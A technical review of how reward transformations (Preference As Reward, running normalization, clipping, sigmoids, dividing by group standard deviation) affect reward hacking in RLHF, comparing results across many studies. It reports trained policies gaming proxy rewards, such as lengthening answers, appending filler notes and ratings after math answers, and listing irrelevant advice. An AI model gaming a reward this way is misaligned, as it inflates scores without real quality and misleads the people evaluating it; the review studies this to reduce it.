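The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. They also trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and normalized advantages. Ten times during this pass, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's responses to 256 test prompts with those of the starting policy, judging each pair in both orders.

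The researchers tuned the other settings so that the proxy reward would keep rising. That suits a study of reward hacking, but a developer who wanted a good chatbot might have used a heavier KL penalty or stopped training sooner. The runs on raw scores may therefore look worse than they would in ordinary practice.

The table below gives the formula for each version. In it, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{.85}$ is the 85th-percentile reference value of the log-sigmoid. The paper's own proposal, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages the sigmoid of the centered score over $M$ reference responses to the same prompt, ten by default:

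$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, again with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rates are percentages against the starting policy, adjusted for the judge's preference for long responses. The third column is for the policy at the end of the epoch, and the fourth is for the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the test prompts.

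| Reward | Formula | After one epoch | Best checkpoint | Average length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | $r$ | 0.1 | 70.5 | 2,008 |
| Running normalization | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03 | 69.9 | 3,183 |
| Running clip | $\text{clip}(r, \mu-s, \mu+s)$ | 0.0 | 70.6 | 3,096 |
| Running min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{.85})$ | 47.6 | 72.2 | 1,556 |
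| PAR | average of $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m)$ | 70.8 | 69.4 | 1,207 |

By the end of the epoch, the judge almost never preferred the policies trained on raw, normalized or clipped scores. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, these policies scored 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 respectively, compared with 4.6 for the starting policy and 5.1 for PAR. According to the abstract, PAR leads its competitors by at least 5 percentage points, but in the results it leads min-max scaling by only 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.

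The study also tested three methods that change the reward model instead of transforming its output. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. Penalizing large scores during reward model training and using a reward model with a separate output for length each gave a win rate of 0%.

### The same peak for every reward

The best checkpoints are nearly indistinguishable, with all six between 69.0% and 72.2%. The best one trained on raw scores did slightly better than PAR's. PAR's final policy also scored higher than its supposedly best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The transformations therefore had little effect on how good the policy became at its peak, but they determined whether it was still good when training ended. Fu and colleagues list PAR's failure to raise the peak among its limitations.

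With raw scores, running normalization, the running clip and the log-sigmoid, the win rate began to fall when the average proxy reward reached about 6. Under min-max scaling and PAR, the proxy reward never got that high during the epoch. PAR also kept the policy from going much beyond an estimated preference of 0.8, where the reward model stopped tracking judged quality.

This fits the inference from Gao and colleagues' results that rescaling moves a run along a fixed curve of true quality without raising the curve. The same seems to hold roughly for the sigmoids in the Gemma experiment, although they do change the optimal policy. The log-sigmoid experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. They are stronger evidence on this question because they compared rewards at equal KL divergence, while most arms of the Gemma experiment used only one KL coefficient.

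Stopping training at the right checkpoint would have worked as well as PAR here. But that checkpoint can't be identified from the proxy reward, so finding it takes a judge more reliable than the reward model. PAR's practical advantage is that a developer who stops somewhat late loses less.

### Why running normalization and min-max scaling ended so far apart

Running normalization and min-max scaling both subtract one number from the score and divide by another, so neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Yet one policy ended at 0.03% and the other at 67.0%.

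PPO normalized the advantages in these runs, so multiplying the whole reward by a constant would have had little effect on the size of the policy's updates. The scale of the score can still matter because it sets the score's weight relative to the KL penalty, changes the values the critic has to learn, and can drift during training as the running statistics change.

The KL penalty is the most likely explanation, although Fu and colleagues did not test this interpretation. Dividing the scores by a larger number makes the KL penalty stronger relative to them. Min-max scaling divides by the range, while running normalization divides by the standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 6.5 standard deviations in a sample of 1,000 and 8.3 in a sample of 33,000, so min-max scaling would make the relative KL penalty six to eight times as strong as running normalization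 does.

This gap could widen because the code subtracts a penalty from the scores of overlong responses before it applies the transformation. Suppose that 1,000 scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the penalty lowers one of them to −30. The standard deviation rises by only 12%, but the range triples. If the code keeps a running minimum, that one score shrinks the differences between the min-max rewards of ordinary responses for the rest of training.

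The next table gives the estimated effective KL coefficient for each arm, assuming that reference scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the range is eight standard deviations, and PAR uses one average reference response. These estimates are only illustrative, because the actual spread of the scores may have been different.

| Reward | Effective KL coefficient at an average reference score | Five points higher | Win rate after one epoch |
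|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Running normalization | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.006 | 0.10 | 47.6 |
| Running min-max | 0.08 | 0.08 | 67.0 |
| PAR | 0.02 | 0.75 | 70.8 |

The two arms with a weak penalty throughout collapsed, and the three with a stronger penalty at high scores did not. The exact order is not very informative, because the log-sigmoid and min-max scaling have similar values at the higher score.

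A separate run supports this explanation more directly. Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores with the KL coefficient raised to 0.1, close to the 0.08 estimated for min-max scaling. (They say they raised it from 0.01, although their list of settings gives the default as 0.005.) The win rate went up and the proxy reward went down, so a stronger penalty was evidently enough to prevent much of the damage without transforming the reward.

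GRPO's group normalization cancels any fixed shift or rescaling of the scores, so running normalization and min-max scaling should perform alike under GRPO if they differ only in scale. Both produced proxy rewards similar to those from raw scores. But GRPO also has no critic, so this result does not show whether scale affected the PPO results through the KL penalty or the critic.

When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, min-max scaling and averaging the weights of several reward models also failed, while PAR maintained its win rate. Min-max scaling doesn't flatten at high scores as PAR does, so a longer run can eventually reach the region where the reward model fails.

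PAR also had a higher win rate than the run with a KL coefficient of 0.1, at a similar proxy reward, which is some evidence that the shape of the curve helps beyond the effect of a stronger penalty. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had tried several coefficients for each reward and compared the policies at equal KL divergence, because 0.1 may not be the best value for raw scores.

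### Running normalization in earlier studies

Three earlier studies divided the reward by a running standard deviation in PPO, and each reported a different effect. The KL penalty can account for most of the disagreement.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO* (2023), which introduced PPO-max, tested reward scaling on its own with a seven-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama. Without any safeguards, the policy's reward kept rising while people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement. Its responses became longer and more repetitive in style, a failure the paper calls *pattern collapse*. Reward scaling made no difference. These runs seem to have had no KL penalty, since the paper adds it only in later experiments. Without that penalty, the scale of the reward should have little effect.

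In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations), and tested running reward normalization with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The running standard deviation stayed roughly constant, so normalization should have had much the same effect in these runs as dividing rewards by a constant.

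Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO on raw scores with the KL coefficient tripled to 0.12, so normalization can be compared with a heavier penalty. The table's first two columns show the share of standard PPO's reward gain that each change preserved, calculated from the average rewards they report. The other two show how often the changed policy beat standard PPO in comparisons judged by a panel of language models.

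| Dataset | Gain kept, running normalization | Gain kept, KL coefficient tripled | Win rate, running normalization | Win rate, KL coefficient tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 57% | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Stack | 51% | 36% | 46% | 45% |
| RLCD | 55% | 73% | 41% | 43% |

Normalization and the heavier penalty had broadly similar effects, as expected if normalization raises the effective KL coefficient. Both eliminated a large part of the reward gain, and neither did better than standard PPO in the judges' comparisons.

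On WebGPT, normalization reduced the reward gain by 43% but left judged quality almost unchanged. Standard PPO lengthened answers from 100 tokens to 230, while PPO with normalization lengthened them only to 128. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of standard PPO's reward gain remained, so most of the reward lost under normalization had come from length. On the other two datasets, normalization significantly lowered the win rate, so some of the lost reward there reflected real improvements, at least by the judges' standards.

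Those standards are questionable because the judges may also favor long answers. On WebGPT, PPO with a reward based only on length beat the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for standard PPO.

In the third study, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), Shen, Zhang and colleagues also used a PPO program that divided rewards by a running standard deviation. But in their runs the standard deviation increased steadily, so the scaled rewards kept shrinking. They report that this significantly impeded learning and that removing the division gave better results.

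In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, running normalization did not prevent the collapse. The KL coefficient there was 0.005, an eighth of the one used for standard PPO in *A Long Way to Go*. Even if normalization doubled it, it would be only a quarter of that value. The comparison is rough, since the reward models had different units. But it suggests why the same formula can seem protective in one paper and useless in another. Normalization multiplies the strength of the KL penalty, so a very weak penalty may still be too weak after it is doubled.

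### Fixed and moving limits on the reward

The running clip did no better than raw scores, but Fu and colleagues found that capping the reward at a fixed ceiling, $\min(r, 5)$, substantially reduced hacking. It produced a higher win rate and a lower proxy reward than training on raw scores.

The likely reason, again as an interpretation, is that the running clip's ceiling rises with the average score. With a standard deviation of 2, once the average score reaches 4, the ceiling reaches 6, the level at which the win rate started to fall. The fixed ceiling stays below 6, but its success depended on someone choosing a number just below that level, and the level is hard to know before a run has gone wrong.

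Between its two limits, the running clip leaves the score in its original units, so the effective KL coefficient stays at 0.005. Its lower limit gives the same reward to a response one standard deviation below average and to complete nonsense. It also limits the program's length penalty, since an overlong response can't fall more than one standard deviation below the mean. This may have contributed to the long responses in that arm, but running normalization has no lower limit and its responses were even longer.

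PPO-max uses nearly the same operation. The running clip can be written as

$$\text{clip}(r, \mu-s, \mu+s) = \mu + s\cdot\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{s}, -1, 1\right)$$

and PPO-max uses the clipped term on the right with an adjustable limit $\delta$ in place of 1. Its developers compared several limits. The runs looked alike at first, but those with looser limits later changed the policy more and reached higher rewards, which the developers did not take as a sign of better responses. A tight limit of 0.3 kept training stable for the length of the experiment. Even so, the reward, the KL divergence and the other measures they tracked kept drifting upward, and they expected the policy to collapse if training went on.

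The developers recommended combining loose clipping with other constraints. They found that only a KL divergence penalty or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long. They did not publish human ratings for each clipping limit, so their results are direct evidence about training stability but only indirect evidence about quality.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of fixed limits in *ODIN*, the paper that introduced the reward model with a separate output for length. They trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, and clipped the score to between $-c$ and $c$ before adding the KL penalty. They searched over three settings of $c$ (2, 4 and no clipping), four KL coefficients, three learning rates, three limits on PPO's probability ratios and three batch settings. A full grid would have 324 combinations, but they did not finish the runs with the smallest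 KL coefficient.

Comparing single runs would have been misleading, because GPT-4, their judge, tends to prefer longer responses. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted each policy's score against its average response length and compared the best scores at each length. They calculated the score from the numbers of wins and losses against Vicuna on 300 prompts:

$$\text{Win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

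A policy with 150 wins, 100 losses and 50 ties would score 66.7. With a suitable $c$, clipping raised the best scores at lengths close to Vicuna's own average of about 220 tokens, so the benefit did not come only from shorter responses. The benefit also held against unclipped runs with many different KL coefficients, which is better evidence for clipping than a comparison with a single unclipped run.

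When Chen and colleagues tried clipping with a simpler algorithm than PPO that has no critic, a limit of $c = 1$ was too tight and hindered learning, because responses that really were better earned little extra reward. They concluded that clipping needs careful tuning. One reason is presumably that they clipped scores whose zero point is arbitrary. If a reward model's average score is 3, a limit of 2 gives most responses the same reward. The best $c$ for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the best $c$ for another.

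Clipping also made the KL coefficient less important. Without clipping, a larger coefficient kept responses short but moved the win score back toward that of the original model. With clipping, the coefficient had little effect when responses were about as long as Vicuna's, presumably because clipping had already removed much of the incentive that a stronger penalty would counteract.

Chen and colleagues ultimately preferred to change the reward model. Their two-output model, trained so that the output used in reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with length, beat the best results from combining clipping and length penalties. Yet the same method ended at 0% in the Gemma experiment, with the longest responses of any arm. The difference is hard to explain because the base model, data and training settings all differed, but it is a reason not to trust any single ranking of these methods.

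### The shape and position of the sigmoid

PAR applies a sigmoid to centered scores. Fu and colleagues tested the effects of the sigmoid and the centering separately by replacing the sigmoid with similar functions and by applying some of them to uncentered scores.

Centered versions achieved higher win rates than uncentered ones. This fits the theoretical prediction that training starts slowly when an arbitrary offset puts the starting policy on a flat part of the curve. Using one reference response per prompt worked about as well as using ten, but a sigmoid without any reference responses did much worse.

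The most informative variant was a sigmoid that the researchers made steeper and shifted to the right:

$$f(z) = \sigma\big(3(z-3)\big)$$

where $z$ is the centered score. At $z = 0$ its slope is about 0.0004, which puts the effective KL coefficient at roughly 2,700 times its nominal value. The slope reaches its maximum of 0.75 at $z = 3$, where the reward model predicts that people would prefer the policy's response 95% of the time. This function therefore provides almost no reward for early improvements and the strongest incentive in the region where the reward model had stopped tracking quality. It produced lower win rates at the start of training and reward hacking later on.

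Like PAR, the shifted sigmoid keeps every reward between 0 and 1. This bound alone was not enough, because the results also depended on where on the scale the pressure to increase the reward was greatest. Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend a reward that grows quickly at first and then levels off gradually.

The PAR paper also argues for the standard sigmoid with an incorrect proof that it minimizes the variance of the policy gradient among smooth, increasing functions that run from 0 to 1 and pass through ½ at $z = 0$. The proof depends on the claim that no function in this family has a smaller average value of $f(z)^2$ when $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. That average is about 0.293 for the sigmoid but about 0.264 for $\sigma(z/2)$, a flatter curve in the same family, and still flatter curves lower it further. The case for PAR's curve therefore rests on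 the experiments, which did not search systematically over widths or upper limits.

### Centering without a sigmoid

Shen and colleagues studied centering on its own, which they call a *contrastive reward*. Before training, they sample up to five responses to each prompt from the reference model and average their scores. During PPO, they subtract this average from the score of the policy's response. For Llama-7B, two outside reward models compared responses from the policy trained this way with responses from ordinary PPO. The table shows how often each preferred the contrastive-reward response.

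| Dataset | UltraRM-13B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless conversations | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Safety prompts | 51.8% | 76.3% |

Both judges show an improvement, but its size differs between them. The difference under UltraRM was almost zero on two of the three datasets. In a further comparison by GPT-4 and human annotators, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of the time on harmlessness, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. These comparisons used only 100 prompts each. For helpfulness, one table gives 58% wins and 35% losses against PPO, and another gives 48% and 29.5% for what appears to be the same comparison.

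Any improvement from centering is surprising, because centering leaves the optimal policy unchanged and PPO's critic already supplies a baseline. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also saw no benefit from centering alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that centering penalizes uncertain rewards and reduces noise. It plausibly does reduce noise, particularly while the critic is still learning, but it doesn't reduce the reward model's errors about which of two responses to a prompt is better.

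Another possible cause is a second change that they made to the reward. Centered rewards were smaller than raw ones, so they multiplied them by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the raw reward}}{\text{running mean of the centered reward}}$$

Suppose the reference responses average 2.5 and the policy's responses average 3. The centered reward then averages 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 6, so every difference between two responses counts six times as much relative to the KL penalty. When the policy's average reaches 4, $\lambda$ falls to 2.7. Scaling by $\lambda$ therefore acts like a KL coefficient that starts very low and rises as the policy improves.

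The multiplier also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If all the scores were 10 points higher, the two values of $\lambda$ would be 26 and 9.3. If the scores were low enough for the raw average to be negative while the centered average was positive, $\lambda$ would be negative and training would favor the worse responses. The experiments therefore tested centering together with a large, changing rescaling, so it is unclear from the results which of the two helped.

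### Is the critic the cause?

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of bounded rewards to their effect on the critic. Very large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic predicts them less accurately. Its errors make the advantages unstable, which can push the policy too far in a single update. In their training curves, the critic loss is smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

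The critic's loss is a squared error in the units of the reward, so a smaller loss doesn't by itself show that the critic is better. If all rewards shrink to a tenth of their size, the loss shrinks to a hundredth, even if the predictions are no more accurate in relative terms. PAR's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its critic loss would be smaller even if its critic were no better.

The theorem that accompanies this argument limits the variance of the return under PAR to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite for the $\gamma = 1$ used in the experiments. But the single final reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed ¼ at any point in training. The return also includes KL penalties on individual tokens, which have no such bound.

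The other arms give better evidence, and most of it suggests that the critic was not the main cause. Running normalization keeps the variance of the rewards near 1, and the running clip keeps them within one standard deviation of the mean, yet both policies collapsed. Hacking decreased with raw scores and a KL coefficient of 0.1, even though raw scores have no upper bound. A critic that predicts poorly should also make it harder for the policy to raise its reward, but the proxy reward rose in the failed runs, so PPO was working well enough to optimize the proxy.

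Bounded rewards may still make training more stable, which is useful whether or not they reduce hacking. An experiment could test this by rescaling only the critic's targets, as Pop-Art does, without changing the balance between reward and penalty. If the critic's relative errors fell but hacking stayed the same, the effect on stability would be separate from the effect on hacking.

### Other models and algorithms

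Fu and colleagues repeated the PPO comparison with Llama3-8B and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations, which added three combinations of model and dataset. PAR stayed robust for one epoch in two of them. With Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, its win rate stayed above 60% from about step 10,000 to step 30,000, but signs of hacking appeared near the end. Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid's rate of convergence toward its upper limit caused this. PAR was still among the three best methods.

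Hacking also looked different on that dataset. When asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, Llama3-8B trained on raw scores listed salt, pepper, tomatoes and onions, then maple syrup and dark chocolate, and then advised the user to sleep eight hours, lift weights and "take a deep breath and take a journey". Each piece of advice is readable and vaguely helpful, unlike the nonsense about celestial gardens. A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with more helpful-sounding additions could keep rewarding such a list long after a person would have lost patience with it.

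The latest version of the paper covers four base models and adds A2C, which puts the KL penalty in the reward as PPO does but doesn't clip probability ratios. PAR did not help in every run of this larger set, making no difference in some and doing slightly worse in others. The experiments use models that are small by current standards, have few random seeds, and measure quality mainly by a language model's judgment. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

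Under GRPO, with groups of five responses, PAR was only slightly better than raw scores, and the advantage came before both runs deteriorated. The win rate and proxy reward both fell late in training, so Fu and colleagues do not count this as reward hacking, and they credit GRPO's reward normalization for preventing it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their PPO results, where running normalization did not prevent reward hacking. GRPO also differs from PPO in dropping the critic, placing the KL penalty in the loss and using a separate divisor for each prompt, and the researchers did not vary any of these separately. When proxy reward and quality fall together, the optimization itself has failed, so the policy may never have optimized the proxy reward enough to exploit the reward model.

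## Experiments that remove the standard deviation from group normalization

Fu and colleagues credited GRPO's normalization with preventing reward hacking in their runs, but they had no run without it for comparison. A direct test is to train the same model twice on the same reward, once dividing by the group's standard deviation and once only subtracting the group's mean. Several teams have done this with chat models, image generators, forecasting agents and mathematics models. Most measured how quickly or well the policy learned its task, and only a few checked whether other measures of quality fell as the reward rose.

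### Chat models trained on a learned reward

Li and colleagues' noise model predicts that dividing by the standard deviation hurts when scores are noisy and close together. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO, with and without the division, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They sampled eight responses per prompt and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Both versions averaged the loss over tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the division.

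The test used three rewards. One was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, either in its four-word sequences or in its meaning. The table gives results with division by the standard deviation, then without it. The win rates are percentages against a fixed opponent, with GPT-4o as judge, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are adjusted for length. The last column shows how many different meanings appeared among the model's answers when it was asked the same question repeatedly.

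| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Score × unusual wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Score × distinct meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation improved eight of the nine results. This consistency is more convincing than any single result, since the error ranges for the two creative-writing results in the first row overlap slightly. Training on the score alone reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, and removing the division restored only 0.20 of that loss.

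These results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether the policy without the division hacked the reward model less or learned more from it. Removing the division also changes the effective KL coefficient, but this probably had little effect because the coefficient was only 0.001.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also uses graded rewards for open-ended tasks. In a diagnostic run without dividing by the standard deviation, the reward rose faster and reached a higher peak, both in training and on validation prompts. This is evidence of faster learning, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward can also score well on validation prompts if the same kind of reward grades them.

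Omitting the division doesn't fix a badly designed reward. Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model with the unusual-wording multiplier, apparently without the division. The model learned to add notes after its final answer on the "tough parts" of the problem, along with a rating of the problem's difficulty. This filler contained word sequences that the other responses lacked, so it raised the reward without improving the solution.

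### Image generators and unseen measures of quality

The image experiments in *GARDO*, by He and colleagues, come closer to testing reward hacking because they measured qualities that the training reward ignored. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with GRPO in groups of 24 images. One proxy reward was text legibility, which is 1 minus the ratio of character errors to the length of the requested text. For example, an image that should read "GARDO" but has one wrong letter scores 0.8. The other proxy, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

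After training, each policy produced four images for each of 200 other prompts. Pretrained models then rated the images. These models included HPSv3, which predicts human preferences, and one that predicts aesthetic appeal. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between images for the same prompt.

| | Before training | With division | Without division | Without division, KL coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
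| **Trained on text legibility** | | | | |
| Proxy reward | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 8.32 | 9.89 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.88 | 5.08 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 19.37 | 21.32 |
| **Trained on GenEval** | | | | |
| Proxy reward | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 6.73 | 6.91 | 10.17 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.80 | 4.91 | 5.15 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 15.60 | 15.91 | 21.73 |

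Without the division, the proxy rewards were almost the same and all the unseen measures were slightly better. The runs in the two middle columns had no KL penalty, so a change in the effective KL coefficient can't explain the difference. The similar proxy rewards make it unlikely that the policy without the division had just learned less. However, both rewards were close to the maximum of 1, where further optimization barely changes the score.

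He and colleagues attribute the improvement to groups in which the reward hardly varies. Suppose 23 of the 24 images reproduce the word perfectly and one has a single wrong letter. With division by the standard deviation, the faulty image gets an advantage of −4.8, the most negative possible in a group of 24. If instead half the images are perfect and half are completely illegible, the illegible ones get only −1. Without the division, the two advantages are −0.19 and −0.5. As the images become uniformly legible, the pressure to fix the last few letters therefore fades without the division but persists with it, possibly at the expense of the rest of the picture.

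Removing the division by the standard deviation only partly mitigated reward hacking, and He and colleagues call the change valuable but insufficient. For the policies trained on legibility, it recovered about half of the loss in aesthetic score, a third of the loss in diversity and 13% of the loss in HPSv3. For those trained on GenEval, it recovered 41%, 5% and 6% of the same losses. All three measures remained below their levels before training. He and colleagues define a proxy reward as hackable if maximizing it can leave the policy worse on the true reward than the reference model was, and by these measures the policies still ended up worse.

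Adding the KL penalty raised HPSv3 much more than removing the division by the standard deviation did. On the legibility task, HPSv3 rose by 0.21 when He and colleagues removed the division and by another 1.57 when they added the penalty. On GenEval, the two increases were 0.18 and 3.26. The penalty also reduced the gain in proxy reward by 18% on legibility and 42% on GenEval. They made this reduction smaller by penalizing only the images with the most suspicious scores (about 10%), periodically resetting the reference model, and rewarding diversity. With these changes, legibility reached 0.92 and HPSv3 stayed at 9.75.

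No run combined the division with a KL penalty, so the penalty's effect is known only for training without the division. The two probably interact, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and dividing by it therefore at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy trained with the division would need a KL coefficient of 0.1 to match the 0.01 used here. Besides having a small benefit of its own, removing the division makes a given KL coefficient more effective.

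Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, also attribute reward hacking to the group's standard deviation. They trained FLUX.1 Dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, on a mix of two learned rewards and used GenEval only for evaluation. The model's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with ordinary group normalization but rose to 0.67 with their method. Their method also reached higher training rewards, so it did not avoid hacking by optimizing less.

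However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the group's standard deviation, because their method makes two changes. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, and it raises the size of each deviation from the group's mean to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a deviation ten times as large as another counts a hundred times as much. Sun and colleagues assume that large advantages are more trustworthy than small ones. That assumption fits the finding by Ono and colleagues that small, unreliable score differences caused much of the damage in their experiments, but it would backfire if an exploit scored far above everything else in its group.

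### Forecasts, where the division distorts a correct reward

The experiments so far used rewards that measure quality imperfectly. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm when the reward is right. The model states probabilities and is rewarded by a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

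Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two responses forecast 70% and 90%. Both are equally far from the truth, so training should not favor either. With the negative squared error as the reward, the 90% forecast gets these advantages:

| Outcome | Chance | Subtracting the mean | Dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | +0.04 | +1 |
| It does not happen | 20% | −0.16 | −1 |
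| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

The scoring rule discourages overconfidence through rare but large penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those penalties to the size of the frequent small rewards, so the more confident forecast receives a higher advantage on average. In larger groups with closely spaced forecasts, the division pushes the policy toward certainty whenever an event is more likely than not. This should have little effect on which outcome the policy considers most likely.

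The experiments match this prediction. *AlphaBet* compares pairs of training runs with GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, that differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation. One pair was trained on the Brier score and the other on a logarithmic score. In both pairs, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores, while the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome remained similar. The forecasts still separated likely events from unlikely ones about as well, but the probabilities had become too extreme.

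Of these ablations, this one measures true quality most clearly, because real events determine the score. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the objective, so the policy learned overconfidence from a reward that would otherwise have penalized it. The result is therefore not an example of overoptimizing a flawed proxy.

### Speed and accuracy in mathematics

With exact right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes little difference in most studies. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with and without this step. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model solved 23.4% of problems on the first attempt with the division and 23.5% without it. Given 128 attempts, it solved about 53.4% either way.

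Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested the choice at a larger scale, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its success rate $R_C$ on held-out problems after an amount $C$ of computation:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

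Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A method can improve the ceiling, the speed or both. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing at all gave similar results. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch version because it did marginally better, and concluded that normalization mainly affects the speed. By comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

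*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, compares the same three options, with the batch version computed over each minibatch. It finds no significant difference in benchmark results or in the growth of response length.

These small effects are unsurprising, because with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most about 2. Mistral also removed problems that its models almost always or never solved, which left fewer groups with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, where the division matters most.

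Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found larger differences, which depended on the training data. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using no KL penalty. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, and removing the standard deviation made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard problems, where rewards continued to vary, removing it made little difference.

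This test removed the standard deviation of the whole batch, so it is not quite an ablation of group normalization. The paper attributes the instability to a tiny divisor producing excessively large gradients, but the division only keeps advantages at their usual size when they would otherwise shrink as the policy masters the problems. Without the division, the gradients shrink while Adam's running average still reflects the larger ones from earlier, so the training steps become smaller. Removing the standard deviation may therefore have worked partly like lowering the learning rate during training.

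In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the group's mean and varied only the divisor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's for both model sizes. They combined the batch's standard deviation with averaging the loss over tokens and called the result Lite PPO. On models that had not yet had instruction training, Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and its more elaborate variant DAPO. The smaller models kept improving with Lite PPO but collapsed soon after their peak with the other two methods.

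Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found that dividing by the group's standard deviation sped up learning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the largest gain on hard problems. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Ge and colleagues compared this method with no division, while Liu and colleagues compared it with using a batch-wide divisor.

These experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking, because the same kind of answer check supplies the reward and measures the result. Such checks can also give full reward to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false problems from their data because this happened often.

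### When the division helps or harms

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when the spread of rewards differs greatly between prompts, as it can with a reward model's scores. The division enlarges small differences in score, which helps the policy learn if those differences reflect real quality but harms it if they are mostly error.

A developer could check for this before training by scoring the same groups with two reward models that differ only in their random seed. If the models often disagree about the best response in groups with closely spaced scores, dividing by the standard deviation would mostly amplify noise. Agreement would be less informative, because the models may share a bias, such as a preference for lists.

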